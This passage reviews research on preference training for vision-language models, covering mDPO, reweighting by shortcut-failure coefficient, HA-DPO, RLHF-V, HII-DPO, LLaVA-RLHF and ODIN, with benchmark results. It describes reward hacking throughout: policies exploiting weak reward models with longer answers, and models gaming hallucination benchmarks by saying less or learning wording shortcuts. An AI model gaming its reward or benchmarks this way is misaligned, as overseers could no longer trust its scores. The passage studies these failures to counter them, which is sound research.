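A policy trained with DPO can also learn text-only shortcuts. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 VLFeedback pairs, once with the images and once without. On MMHalBench, a hallucination test in which GPT-4 marks answers from 0 to 6, the version trained without images did as well or slightly better.

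This evidence is weaker than it looks, because ordinary DPO raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28, which left little gain for the images to account for. Still, if the pairs had trained Bunny to use visual detail better, removing the images should have lowered its score somewhat.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to add comparisons in which only the image changes. The question and the chosen answer stay the same, and the model has to give the answer a higher reward with the original image than with a small random crop of it. In the notation used earlier for DPO, with m for the original image and m′ for the crop, the extra loss is

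−log σ(β × [log(π(chosen | m) / π₀(chosen | m)) − log(π(chosen | m′) / π₀(chosen | m′))]).

The wording is identical on both sides, so the model can't use it to tell them apart. This comparison, combined with a term that keeps the chosen answer from becoming less likely, raised Bunny's score to 2.96 and lowered its hallucination rate to 42%, from 56% with ordinary DPO. On another benchmark, Bunny mentioned 67.4% of the objects in an image, down from 74.1%, so some of the improvement may come from saying less. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose less, from 2.14 with ordinary DPO to 2.39.

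Data with obvious shortcuts can still improve a policy. When Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the POVID pairs, the share of its captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 66.8% to 39.6%. Adding rejected answers that the model produced from noisy images lowered it further, to 31.8%. Training on VLFeedback pairs lowered it only to 56.3%. A policy that learns to leave out commonplace extras will invent fewer objects even if it uses the image no better than before. But the fully trained model also scored higher for detailed description, at 60.1 against 53.4, so it hadn't simply stopped describing things.

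An experiment by Li, Xie and colleagues provides evidence against the idea that length alone drives this kind of training. They ignored GPT-4V's ratings and always marked the longest answer as chosen. The policy, Qwen-VL-Chat, got worse on a perception benchmark (from 1439 to 1334) and slightly better on a mixed-abilities benchmark (from 45.7 to 46.8). The researchers suggest that reward hacking through long answers may not be common in vision-language models, but the experiment doesn't really test that. It shows that training a policy to prefer length brings little benefit on benchmarks, some of which require answers in a set format. This is what one would expect if length were a poor guide to quality.

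When the same policy was trained on GPT-4V's actual ratings, its average answer on MMHalBench grew from 22.3 to 27.3 words and its score rose from 2.89 to 3.02. Here the longer answers contained slightly fewer hallucinations, or at least scored better on the benchmark.

### Giving less weight to pairs that the wording settles

Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can clean shortcuts out of a dataset by hand, since many are too subtle for people to notice. They leave the pairs as they are and change how much each one counts. Two copies of the reward model train side by side, one with the images and one without. For each pair, let L be the loss of the copy with images and Lₜ the loss of the text-only copy. The weight of the pair, which they call the shortcut-failure coefficient, is

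w = Lₜ / (L + Lₜ),

and the copy with images trains on w × L instead of L. The weight is recalculated throughout training, and the algorithm treats it as a fixed number at each step, so the model can't lower its loss by manipulating the weight. After training, developers discard the text-only copy, and the finished model costs no more to run than an ordinary one.

Four cases with invented losses illustrate the formula. A loss of 0.1 means a copy gives the recorded choice a probability of about 90%, a loss of 0.5 about 61%, and a loss of 2 about 14%.

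| Case | Text-only loss | Loss with image | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the copy with the image favours the recorded choice | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| The text-only copy is already sure of it | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Both copies fail | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Both copies succeed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

In the first two cases, the copy with images has the same loss, so ordinary training would treat the pairs alike. Reweighting gives the first pair nearly five times the influence of the second. In the beach example, if people chose the short caption and the text-only copy still scores the long one higher, the pair gains weight as soon as the copy with images starts using the photograph to score the short one higher.

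The third row shows a limit of the formula. When both copies fail on a pair, the pair gets no extra weight, even though text alone can't settle it. Because the formula compares the two copies, it gives more weight to pairs where the image has already begun to help. Li and colleagues express this in terms of information. If the image removes a share ρ of the uncertainty left by the text, the weight is roughly 1 / (2 − ρ), which rises from one half when the image adds nothing to 1 when it removes all of that uncertainty.

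Reweighting raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on familiar data from 91.4% to 90.2%, halving the gap between them. Shortcut-failure degradation fell in all six combinations of training and test set. Smaller versions of the model also improved on unfamiliar data, by 6.4 points with 2 billion parameters and 6.8 with 4 billion, compared with 10.4 for the main model.

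Li and colleagues also tried making the images easier to read by cutting them into more pieces, which the model encodes separately. This somewhat improved ordinary reward models on unfamiliar data, except for the one trained on VLFeedback. Going from 6 pieces to 12 barely reduced shortcut-failure degradation, so encoding images in more detail was not enough to stop the models from relying on shortcuts.

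### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Accuracy on pairs matters only if it leads to better answers. In a direct test of this, InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers to each question in three benchmarks, a reward model picked the one it scored highest, and GPT-4o graded that answer. MM-Vet tests a mixture of visual skills, LLaVA-Bench tests helpfulness and reasoning, and MMHal-V is a version of MMHalBench in which the judge is also given the image.

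| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single answer) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, ordinary | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, ordinary | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, ordinary | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Two of the ordinary reward models picked answers that scored worse than a single answer generated without selection. The gap was 3.5 points on MM-Vet for the model trained on RLHF-V, and the model trained on POVID caused a similar drop on LLaVA-Bench. With 64 answers to choose from, a reward model has many chances to pick one that fits its shortcut. Reweighting raised both models' results to at least the level of a single answer and improved scores in all nine comparisons.

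The gains are smallest on MMHal-V, the hallucination benchmark, where they would be most welcome. Two of the three are 0.04 and 0.06 on a six-point scale, while the gains on LLaVA-Bench are 4.2 to 6.5 points out of 100. GPT-4o judged both benchmarks, and it tends to favour the more informative answer even when that answer is wrong, so some of the improvement on LLaVA-Bench could reflect this bias. Comparing the lengths of the selected answers and having people check them against the images would help to settle this.

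Reweighting may not help when GPT-4V mislabelled a pair because it misread the image. If the wording doesn't predict the mistake, the wrong label keeps much of its influence. Reweighting also can't supply examples that a dataset lacks. In POVID, a model given only the text can eventually identify the preferred answer in nearly every pair, so few pairs could teach a model to use the image. Because the second copy receives only text, it can't detect a shortcut in the images, such as a type of background that happens to go with one kind of answer. Li and colleagues suggest replacing it with a copy that receives only the suspect feature, but they didn't test this.

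### Reweighting and new kinds of pairs since 2025

Later work also weights pairs unequally but measures difficulty in other ways. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, found that DPO on image data learns mostly from pairs whose answers are easy to tell apart. They estimate how easy a pair is with two existing models. CLIP measures how much better the chosen answer matches the image than the rejected one does, and a vision-language model measures how much more probable the chosen answer is. Easy pairs get a larger β, up to twice the normal value, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point on those pairs. This narrowed the reward gap between the easiest and hardest pairs.

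The two methods can treat the same pair in opposite ways. Suppose two captions are identical except that the wrong one says the dog is blue. CLIP may distinguish them easily, so Qiu and colleagues' method would give the pair less weight. A text-only copy has no information about the dog's colour and would struggle to distinguish them, so Li and colleagues' formula would give the pair more weight. The second treatment seems better for teaching a model to use the image.

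*DynaCF* (2026) also reweights pairs during training, based on how much the reward changes when superficial features of the chosen answer change. It was tested only on text and leaves reward models for images to future work.

*BaseReward* (2025) reports that adding text-only preference data improves reward models for images. Such data can teach a model what a relevant or well-reasoned answer looks like, and because it contains no images, the model isn't ignoring any when it learns from it. Learning from text becomes a problem when the model relies on wording to judge facts that only the image can confirm.

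Li, Fan and colleagues changed the training pairs instead of reweighting them. They used captions from the web as the chosen answers and made most of the rejected ones through small automatic edits, such as changing "two brown horses beside a red fence" to "two brown horses beside a blue fence". The author and style stay the same, and the length also stays the same in two thirds of the pairs. They then trained a small scoring layer, without human preference labels, on top of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model that they left unchanged. With the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, the resulting reward model scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o.

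Two variants used less careful pairs. In one, people wrote the chosen captions and a model wrote the rejected ones. The reward model scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below guessing, and when used to choose among captions, it consistently picked captions with more hallucinations. It had apparently learned to recognise human writing, which didn't help when a model had written all the candidates. In the other variant, the rejected caption belonged to a different image. That reward model reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on the benchmark than the same model without training, because it relied more on length and style.

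Even the careful edits let the models use length as a shortcut. On the Multimodal RewardBench pairs where the right answer to a question about a stranger is "unclear", the 2-billion-parameter version scored 99.8% and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 18.7%. Li, Fan and colleagues attribute this gap to length, which the two versions reward in opposite directions although they trained on the same kinds of edits. The lengths differed in a third of the caption pairs, and in those the edited caption was only about 5% shorter.

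A high benchmark score also didn't guarantee that a reward model would choose better captions. When these models picked the best of 16 captions, the chosen captions contained about as many invented objects as the policy's default ones. A version trained on the policy's own outputs, labelled good or bad by automatic checks, cut the rate of hallucinated captions by 5.1 points, although 70% of its training pairs consisted of a right and a wrong answer to a question. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, lower than the versions trained on edited captions.

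## Preference pairs matched for style and length

Developers can build pairs whose two answers differ in accuracy and as little else as possible, instead of reweighting pairs that contain a text-only shortcut. Early attempts gave both answers the same style, and later ones limited the difference to a few words or a single sentence.

### Rewriting both answers in GPT-4's style

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, wanted a true and a false description of each of 2,000 photographs. The vision-language models of the time rarely wrote a detailed description without an error, so the researchers had GPT-4 compare each description, sentence by sentence, with people's notes on the photograph and replace the sentences it judged false. As a result, the true descriptions were partly in GPT-4's words, while the false ones were entirely in the original model's. A model trained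 on such pairs can learn to write like GPT-4 without becoming more accurate.

To remedy this, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite both descriptions three times without changing or adding any detail, as part of a method called HA-DPO. To check the result, they plotted the probabilities the model assigned to the true and the false descriptions. The two distributions were clearly separate before the rewriting and overlapped afterwards. This is a fairly weak check, because a model can assign equal probabilities to two sets of texts that are easy to tell apart.

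They also trained MiniGPT-4, an early open model, with and without the control, and measured how much its descriptions repeated themselves. With β at 0.1, only 25.9% of four-word sequences were distinct without the control, compared with 90.0% with it and 98.0% before training. The model trained without the control often repeated the same word or sentence. With β at 1, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, 91.8% were distinct without the control and 95.4% with it. Mismatched pairs can therefore make a model's writing very repetitive, but the comparison doesn't show whether matching them reduces hallucination.

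After training on the matched pairs, the share of MiniGPT-4's sentences that contained a hallucination fell only from 47.3% to 44.4%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 36.7% to 34.0%. MiniGPT-4's accuracy on one set of yes-or-no questions about objects rose much more, from 51% to 86%. But it had answered "yes" to nearly 99% of these questions before training, so the gain may have come mostly from answering "no" more often.

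Descriptions in the same style can also differ in length. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 marked the trees, sky and clouds in a skiing scene as hallucinations because the notes didn't mention them. The three rewritten false descriptions each have more than 80 words, while the three true ones each have fewer than 50. A policy trained on this example could learn to write less and to leave out the sky, even though it may well be in the photograph.

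Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, later tested the effect of rewriting. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 8,600 preference pairs in its own words, and separately on the same pairs after GPT-4 had rewritten both sides. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench, which is the share of descriptions that mention a common object missing from the photograph, fell from 52.7% to 4.3% with the model's own words and to 4.8% with GPT-4's. On the mixed-abilities benchmark MM-Vet, the model scored 31.1 before training, 32.6 with its own words and 31.3 with GPT-4's. Whose style the two answers shared therefore hardly affected hallucination, but the model lost most of its gain in general ability when the pairs were in GPT-4's words. The paper did not test pairs with only one side rewritten, which would have shown how much sharing a style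 matters.

### Correcting only the wrong words

*RLHF-V*, also from 2023, had people correct the errors and leave the rest of the answer alone. It divides the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer into three parts:

difference = wanted behaviour + shallow bias + linguistic variance.

The wanted behaviour is what training should teach, such as accuracy. A shallow bias is a feature that happens to be common in chosen answers, such as a favourite word, and it can lead to reward hacking. Linguistic variance is the range of ways to say the same thing. It makes the wanted behaviour harder to pick out, so training needs more data, but it doesn't push the policy in a wrong direction.

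Suppose a model describes the beach photograph as "A brown dog stands on a beach beside two red balls, and a man watches from the dunes." Another model writes, "On a sandy shore we see a dog with brown fur and a single red ball." An annotator would rightly choose the second answer, but training on this pair would also reward "we see", "sandy shore" and a shorter description. A correction of the first answer might read, "A brown dog stands on a beach beside one red ball, and nobody watches from the dunes." This keeps the opening, the order and nearly all the wording, so a model trained on the first answer and its correction would mainly learn the number of balls and the absence of the man.

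The researchers collected 1,400 corrected answers, which averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects made up 41.2% of the corrections, positions 20.3% and numbers 16.5%. For training, they used a form of DPO that gives corrected words five times the weight of the others. If 10 of an answer's 60 words are corrections, those words make up half of its score instead of a sixth. They also divided the score by the total weight so that length alone wouldn't raise it.

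People then checked the trained model's answers to 146 questions. The share with an object error fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, a relative reduction of 34.8%, which is the figure the paper puts first. The share with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, but half of that drop came from an earlier step, in which the researchers trained the model on short human answers to visual questions. That step alone lowered the hallucination rate to 65.1%. It didn't reduce object errors, so the whole drop in those came from the corrections. Giving extra weight to corrected words made little difference, since ordinary DPO on the same pairs lowered the hallucination rate to 57.5%.

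The model also seemed to learn more from each correction than from each overall ranking of answers. When trained on 200 corrections, it hallucinated about as often as when trained on roughly ten times as many ranked pairs from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. The two datasets also differ in their questions, answers and annotators, so matching for style and length may explain only part of this result.

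### Sampling both answers from one model

Human correction is slow. A follow-up paper, *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), instead sampled several answers to each question from the same model with the same settings. These answers have the same style on average, without anyone rewriting them.

An open model checked each answer claim by claim, and the answer with fewer rejected claims became the chosen answer. This favours short answers, which make fewer claims. Yu and colleagues therefore dropped pairs in which the chosen answer was too short, until the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers differed by less than one word. The answers in a single pair can still differ greatly in length, but a policy can no longer gain on average by preferring shorter answers.

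Training a model with and without same-model sampling directly tests the effect of matching. LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 54.5% before training to 25.7% without same-model sampling and 10.1% with it. Matching may not explain all of the extra reduction, because a model may also learn more easily from answers it could have written itself.

### Pairs that differ in one sentence

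Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, combine closely matched preference pairs with a new kind of image. They start from 8,000 photographs and mask an object in each until a detector no longer finds it. They keep a masked image if the missing object still appears in at least five of the model's ten descriptions. Bathrooms without a visible sink and railways without a train are typical cases.

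The model then describes these images one sentence at a time, a method Yang and colleagues take from Peng and colleagues. The two answers in a pair share everything up to a certain point and then continue with different sentences. Both might begin "A brown dog stands on a beach." The chosen answer continues "A red ball lies beside it", and the rejected one "A man in a blue jacket watches it." The logarithm of an answer's probability splits into two terms:

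log π(answer) = log π(shared opening) + log π(last sentence | shared opening).

The term for the opening is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the DPO loss. Training therefore compares only the two final sentences, and nothing in the opening can act as a shortcut by itself.

HII-DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 52.7% to 4.0%. It also lowered the rate of a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 15.0% to 2.8%, but that model's MM-Vet score dropped from 72.0 to 69.8.

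Three comparisons help to separate the effect of matching from that of new data. All use LLaVA-1.5-7B and give the rate on Object HalBench.

| Study | Looser pairs | Closer pairs | Rate with looser pairs | Rate with closer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | No same-model control | Sampled from one model | 25.7% | 10.1% |
| Peng and colleagues | Whole descriptions | Single sentences | 10.1% | 4.3% |
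| Yang and colleagues | Whole descriptions | Single sentences | 12.5% | 4.0% |

In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the sentence method also produced more pairs per image, so the 8.5-point gain isn't due to matching alone. Peng and colleagues used 8,600 pairs in each version and still found a gain of 5.8 points. But training on the looser pairs had already removed most of the hallucinations, and close matching improved on that result.

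To test the choice of images, Yang and colleagues masked objects at random and kept the rest of the method the same. The rate on Object HalBench was 9.3% instead of 4.0%. The difference was larger on their own benchmark of masked photographs, where the model mentioned the missing object in 68.6% of descriptions before training, 37.2% after training on randomly masked images and 18.8% after training on the selected ones. A large gain is expected on this benchmark because its images come from the same masking process as the training images. On Object HalBench, which uses ordinary photographs, Peng and colleagues' model, trained without any masked images, reached 5.5% in Yang and colleagues' tests.

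### Keeping descriptions the same length

In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) show how quickly a mismatch in length can affect a policy. Their method, HalluVL-DPO, has a model write both answers in each pair, using prompts with added hints about which objects are present. A correct hint tends to produce a truthful answer, while an incorrect hint tends to produce a hallucination.

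At first they gave a hint for only one of the two answers. They then tried two alternatives. One gives opposite hints for the two answers. The other takes a finished description, replaces one sentence with a claim about an absent object, and lets the model continue from there. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the average lengths in tokens were:

| How the pair was made | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Hint for one answer | 94.6 | 185.1 |
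| Opposite hints for both answers | 106.3 | 103.0 |
| False sentence inserted | 173.4 | 172.1 |

Training only on descriptions of the first kind made the model's captions more than 70% shorter. The chosen answers in the training data were only about 50% shorter than the rejected ones, so the captions shrank by more than the difference in the data. DPO keeps rewarding a larger gap in probability between the chosen and rejected answers, and it has no target length.

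Khayatan and colleagues found that all three kinds of preference pair reduced hallucination. In their example, the two matched kinds also kept the caption closer to its original length and preserved more of its correct details, so matching mainly affected how much the model still described.

The final training set takes a third of its descriptions from each method, so some of the mismatch remains. Based on the averages above, chosen descriptions in such a mix would average about 125 tokens and rejected ones about 153. After training on this set, which also contains several kinds of question, the share of captions that mention an object not in the image fell from 37.8% to 23.4% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 53% to 12% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. These drops combine the effects of length matching and new data, and no comparison separates the two.

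### Traces that matching leaves behind

Even when two answers are matched for style and length, their wording can still reveal which one is wrong. The inserted sentences in HalluVL-DPO start from ten fixed patterns, such as "The image shows" or "The scene includes" followed by an object that is not in the image. These patterns mark the rejected answers, so a policy could learn to avoid the phrases instead of the error, much as reward models learned to recognise the errors inserted in POVID.

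Human corrections can also often be recognized from the text alone. The text-only reward model that Li and colleagues trained on a larger set of RLHF-V pairs could usually pick out the corrected answer. The beach example suggests one reason. When an answer mentions a man who isn't in the image, the annotator must either delete the mention, which shortens the answer, or write something like "nobody watches from the dunes", which few people would say unprompted.

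Pairs with a shared opening could contain a subtler clue. Peng and colleagues allow only verified objects in the opening, so the absent object in the rejected sentence is always new to the description. They prefer chosen sentences that mention at least one object from the opening again. A policy could therefore do well by avoiding new objects, whatever the image shows. But when they used chosen sentences that mention nothing from the opening, the hallucination rate was 4.6%, almost the same as the original 4.3%. This suggests that the clue wasn't responsible for most of the improvement, although that version used 14,000 pairs instead of 8,600.

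Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, examined models trained on Peng and colleagues' pairs in another way. They measured how strongly a model prefers the chosen sentence, removed the preceding description, and measured again:

contextual preference gain = preference with the description − preference without it.

After ordinary DPO, the gain was close to zero for most pairs. Ko and colleagues see this as a weakness because models with a higher gain hallucinated less. They added a term to the loss that rewards a higher gain and reported that this cut Qwen2-VL-2B's hallucination rate by 36%.

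A gain near zero also means the model wasn't relying much on whether an object was new to the description, because that can't be determined without the opening. It must have been using the image, the wording of the sentence itself, or both. Removing the image instead of the description would help separate these. One could also train a text-only reward model on the matched pairs, as Li and colleagues did with other datasets. If it picked the chosen sentence only about half the time on new pairs, that would be good evidence that the matching worked.

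### Accurate answers that leave things out

Object HalBench counts objects that a description mentions but the image doesn't contain. It doesn't count objects that the description leaves out. "A dog on a beach" therefore gets a perfect score if the photograph shows a dog and a beach, however much else it shows. Matching the lengths of the two answers in each training pair makes it harder for a model to improve its score by saying less, but the model can still replace specific claims with vague ones of the same length.

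The models in *RLHF-V* illustrate the trade-off. GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per answer as the corrected model, whose developers attributed the gap mainly to GPT-4V's higher image resolution and stronger language model. When they trained their own model on 1,200 of GPT-4V's descriptions, it mentioned 1.8 times as many objects as before. But it had learned to write in more detail than it could reliably identify, and the share of its answers with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, which wiped out the earlier gain.

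HalluVL-DPO shows the opposite problem. Many of its training questions assume that an absent object is present, such as "What colour is the chair?" when there is no chair. Training raised the rate at which LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected such false assumptions from 5.9% to 83.5%. But on another benchmark, where the objects were present, the share of answers that accepted their presence fell from 100% to 75.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 88.0% to 75.3% for Qwen2-VL-7B, so both models wrongly denied or declined to confirm about a quarter of the objects.

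Yang and colleagues found a similar drawback when they used their masked photographs the way mDPO uses cropped ones, training the model to give the same answer a lower probability with the altered image. Adding these comparisons to Peng and colleagues' pairs lowered the hallucination rate from 5.5% to 1.5%, but also lowered accuracy on general visual questions from 78.4% to 77.0%. If someone masks only the ball in the beach photograph, "A brown dog beside a red ball" is still right about the dog, yet training makes the whole sentence less probable. Yang and colleagues say this makes models answer more briefly and describe details less often.

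To avoid rewarding silence, a pair can contain two answers that both say an object is present when it is, with only one describing it correctly. Khayatan and colleagues include such pairs. In one, an answer describes the lights on a skyscraper as blue and white, and the other describes them as red and yellow. When they replaced these pairs with other kinds, results got worse on every benchmark they compared. However, GPT-5 mini wrote the wrong answers and the model being trained wrote the right ones. The prompt asked GPT-5 mini to keep the style and detail similar, but any remaining difference could again teach the model being trained whose writing to prefer.

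## Limits on answer length in LLaVA-RLHF and InternLM-XComposer2.5

Building matched pairs takes work because someone has to rewrite, correct or resample the answers. Developers can instead limit length directly, by penalizing the policy for each token it writes or by dropping the pairs whose answers differ most in length before training the reward model. These limits are easy to apply, but it is harder to find out whether they make answers more accurate.

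### Three additions to a weak reward model

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) present LLaVA-RLHF as the first vision-language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They paid about $3,000 for 10,000 human choices between answers about images. They told annotators to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only if the two tied.

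Despite these strict instructions, the reward model was weak and sometimes missed hallucinations in the policy's answers. It probably misread images in similar ways to the policy, because both started from the same kind of fine-tuned model. Sun and colleagues also noticed that RLHF tended to make answers wordier. They write that users and automatic judges may favor these longer answers, but that the extra text tends to add hallucinations.

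They made three additions. The first gives the reward model written facts about the image. For everyday photographs, these are five human-written captions, and for some multiple-choice questions, they are three human-written explanations of the right answer. The reward model receives them both in training and when scoring, but the policy never does. If none of the five captions of the beach photograph mentions a man, the reward model can count that against an answer describing a man in a blue jacket, even if it can't read the image well. Short captions are less help with small details, such as whether the dog's ears are pricked.

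The second addition applies to questions with a known answer, such as "yes" or option B. A correct answer earns 2 points and a wrong one earns nothing.

The third is a charge for length:

length term = c × (tokens in the answer) / 896,

where 896 is the maximum length. The coefficient c is −10 for general questions, −40 for requests for a detailed description and +2.5 for complex reasoning. An extra 100 tokens therefore costs 1.1 points in a general answer and 4.5 in a description, but earns 0.3 in a reasoning answer. An unfinished answer loses 8 points.

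The length penalty on descriptions is severe. If the reward model's scores are added to the total unscaled, a description that is 100 tokens longer gets a higher total only when the reward model assigns it about a 99% probability of being the better one. Lamparth and colleagues tested token penalties of up to 8 points per 100 tokens on a text model. At the highest penalty, the average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on open-ended trivia fell from 56% to 41%. The two studies use different reward models, so their penalties aren't directly comparable.

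### The airport in Houston

In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the question is where a photograph was taken. The reference answer, based on the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas", is that the photo shows an airport in Houston. Before RLHF, the model answered in eight words that the photo was taken at the Houston airport. LLaVA-RLHF answered in 59 words, placing the scene in the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport and saying that a large sign shows the airport's name.

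Sun and colleagues present this as a more helpful answer. The airport name may be right, but Houston has more than one commercial airport. The answer also claims that the sign shows the name, while the reference mentions only the slogan. The answer resembles the one that invented a park's name and said it was inscribed on a bench.

The length penalty was too small to rule this answer out. It has roughly 65 more tokens than the eight-word answer, which lowers its score by about 0.7 points on a general question. A reward model that favoured the longer answer by odds of two to one would have offset that penalty.

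Another example is a question about the gender of a motorcycle's rider, when nobody is riding it. Before RLHF, the model answered "a man". After RLHF, its answer was more accurate because it said that the image shows only a parked motorcycle, but it was padded to about 80 words and included a warning against assumptions about gender.

### No test of the length charge alone

Sun and colleagues compared several ways of training a 7-billion-parameter policy. On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers relative to its own. MMHalBench, which Sun and colleagues created, tests for hallucination, and MMBench tests general ability with multiple-choice questions.

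| Training | Size of reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHalBench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 7 billion | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 13 billion | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| RLHF with the three additions | 13 billion | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

With ordinary RLHF, the larger reward model raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 5.6 points but did not change the MMHalBench score. Sun and colleagues explain that the policy exploited the reward model by writing longer answers instead of hallucinating less. This is plausible, but they do not report answer lengths with these scores.

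The last row adds the captions, the known answers and the length penalty together. No version has the length penalty alone or everything except the penalty, so the gain of 0.3 on MMHalBench could come entirely from the captions.

Although the score rose, the share of answers containing hallucinations barely changed with RLHF, going from 67% to 68% for the smaller model and from 55% to 57% for the larger one. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so these changes amount to one or two answers. Better fine-tuning data had already lowered the rates from 76% for the smaller model and 84% for the larger one. The MMHalBench score can rise without a fall in hallucinations because GPT-4 is told to consider how informative an answer is as well.

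On LLaVA-Bench, both models improved most on complex reasoning, the only type of question for which training added a bonus for longer answers. The smaller model gained 14.5 points there and the larger one 16.2, compared with gains of 4 to 8 points on conversation and detailed description. The bonus was small and the reasoning itself may have improved, but a judge that favors long explanations would produce the same pattern.

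Sun and colleagues also tried using their improved reward model to filter training data. LLaVA-Bench scores stayed between 81.2 and 81.8 whether they removed 30%, 50% or 70% of the data, and results on the hallucination test hardly changed. They suggest that the reward model's limitations may be one reason for this.

### Dropping pairs with a much longer chosen answer

Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, limited length at an earlier stage. They built a 7-billion-parameter reward model from InternLM-XComposer2.5, an open vision-language model. Some of the reward model's training pairs came from existing collections, including WildVision's votes and VLFeedback, in which the chosen answer is usually the longer one. Before training, they removed pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one, to stop the model from associating length with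 quality.

The rule removes pairs in which the chosen answer is much longer but keeps pairs in which the rejected answer is much longer. Suppose the chosen answer is longer in 60 of 100 pairs and shorter in the other 40. If the rule removes 20 of the 60, the remaining pairs favour longer and shorter answers equally. If it removes 30, they favour shorter answers by 40 to 30. The rule also discards pairs in which people chose a long answer because the short one left out something they needed.

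Zang and colleagues then used the reward model to train a chat model with PPO, and repeated the process without the length limit. They also had the chat model trained with the limit write four answers to each question, and used the reward model to pick one. Judge models scored the answers on all four benchmarks. The token counts are for answers on WildVision.

| Version of the chat model | Average tokens | WildVision | MIA-Bench | MM-MT-Bench | MM-Vet v2 |
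|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | not given | 37.5 | 80.4 | 3.85 | 45.8 |
| PPO with the limit | 274 | 74.6 | 84.0 | 5.70 | 54.8 |
| PPO without the limit | 361 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 5.86 | 56.6 |
| PPO with the limit, best of four | 283 | 77.7 | 87.3 | 6.03 | 56.3 |

Removing the limit made answers 32% longer and raised every score. Zang and colleagues explain that judges tend to favour longer answers, even when the extra detail is unnecessary, because the benchmarks' instructions don't penalise length. They kept the limit because they were optimising "user experience, not benchmark scores".

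Their explanation fits what other studies have found about judges, but the experiment doesn't confirm it. The ablation includes no human ratings and no measure of hallucination, so the extra 87 tokens could have been padding, hallucinations or useful detail. MIA-Bench tests whether a model follows instructions, and a longer answer may follow more of them. The reward model trained without the limit also had more pairs to learn from, which could have made it better for reasons unrelated to length.

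*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a finding by Singhal and colleagues that a reward based on length alone reproduces most of the improvement from RLHF in text-only chat models. It adds that nobody has tested whether length inflates the scores of vision-language models in this way. In the ablation, which bears on this question, PPO with the limit raised the WildVision score by 37.1 points, and removing the limit added only 1.6. On MIA-Bench the gains were 3.6 and 3.0, so longer answers may matter much more there. PPO with the limit may also have lengthened answers, so part of the 37.1 points could come from length too.

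One experiment with VLFeedback marked the longest answer as chosen, which comes closer to rewarding length alone. This brought little benefit, but the benchmarks used there depended less on a judge's taste. Zang and colleagues' results also differed by type of benchmark. PPO nearly doubled the WildVision score, but it changed scores by between −1.7 and +3.1 points on nine benchmarks with short answers that a program can check. Some difference was to be expected, because they had chosen training questions mainly to improve chat.

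Picking the best of four answers raised the WildVision score by 3.1 points and added only 9 tokens. If the extra tokens helped at the same rate as in the ablation, they would account for less than 0.2 points. Zang and colleagues conclude that the reward model picked better answers and didn't exploit length. The calculation supports their claim about length, but the chosen answers could still be more polished or more informative without being more accurate.

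Results on RM-Bench, a text-only benchmark, are direct evidence that the reward model still responds to style after training without lopsided pairs. Each hard pair in the benchmark sets a correct but plainer answer against a wrong one in a more elaborate style. The reward model chose correctly in 47.4% of the hard pairs, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 87.5% of the easy pairs.

### ODIN's separate score for length

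Dropping pairs loses data, and a token charge needs tuning. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to avoid both problems in text models. Their reward model produces two scores from the same internal features, one for quality and one for length, and the sum of the two has to explain people's choices. An extra term in the loss pushes length into its own score:

|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length.

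This term is lowest when the quality score is unrelated to length and the length score tracks length perfectly. Another term keeps the two scores from relying on the same features. After training, the researchers discard the length score and use only the quality score to train the policy.

The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy on test pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Splitting the pairs by length gives a less favourable picture:

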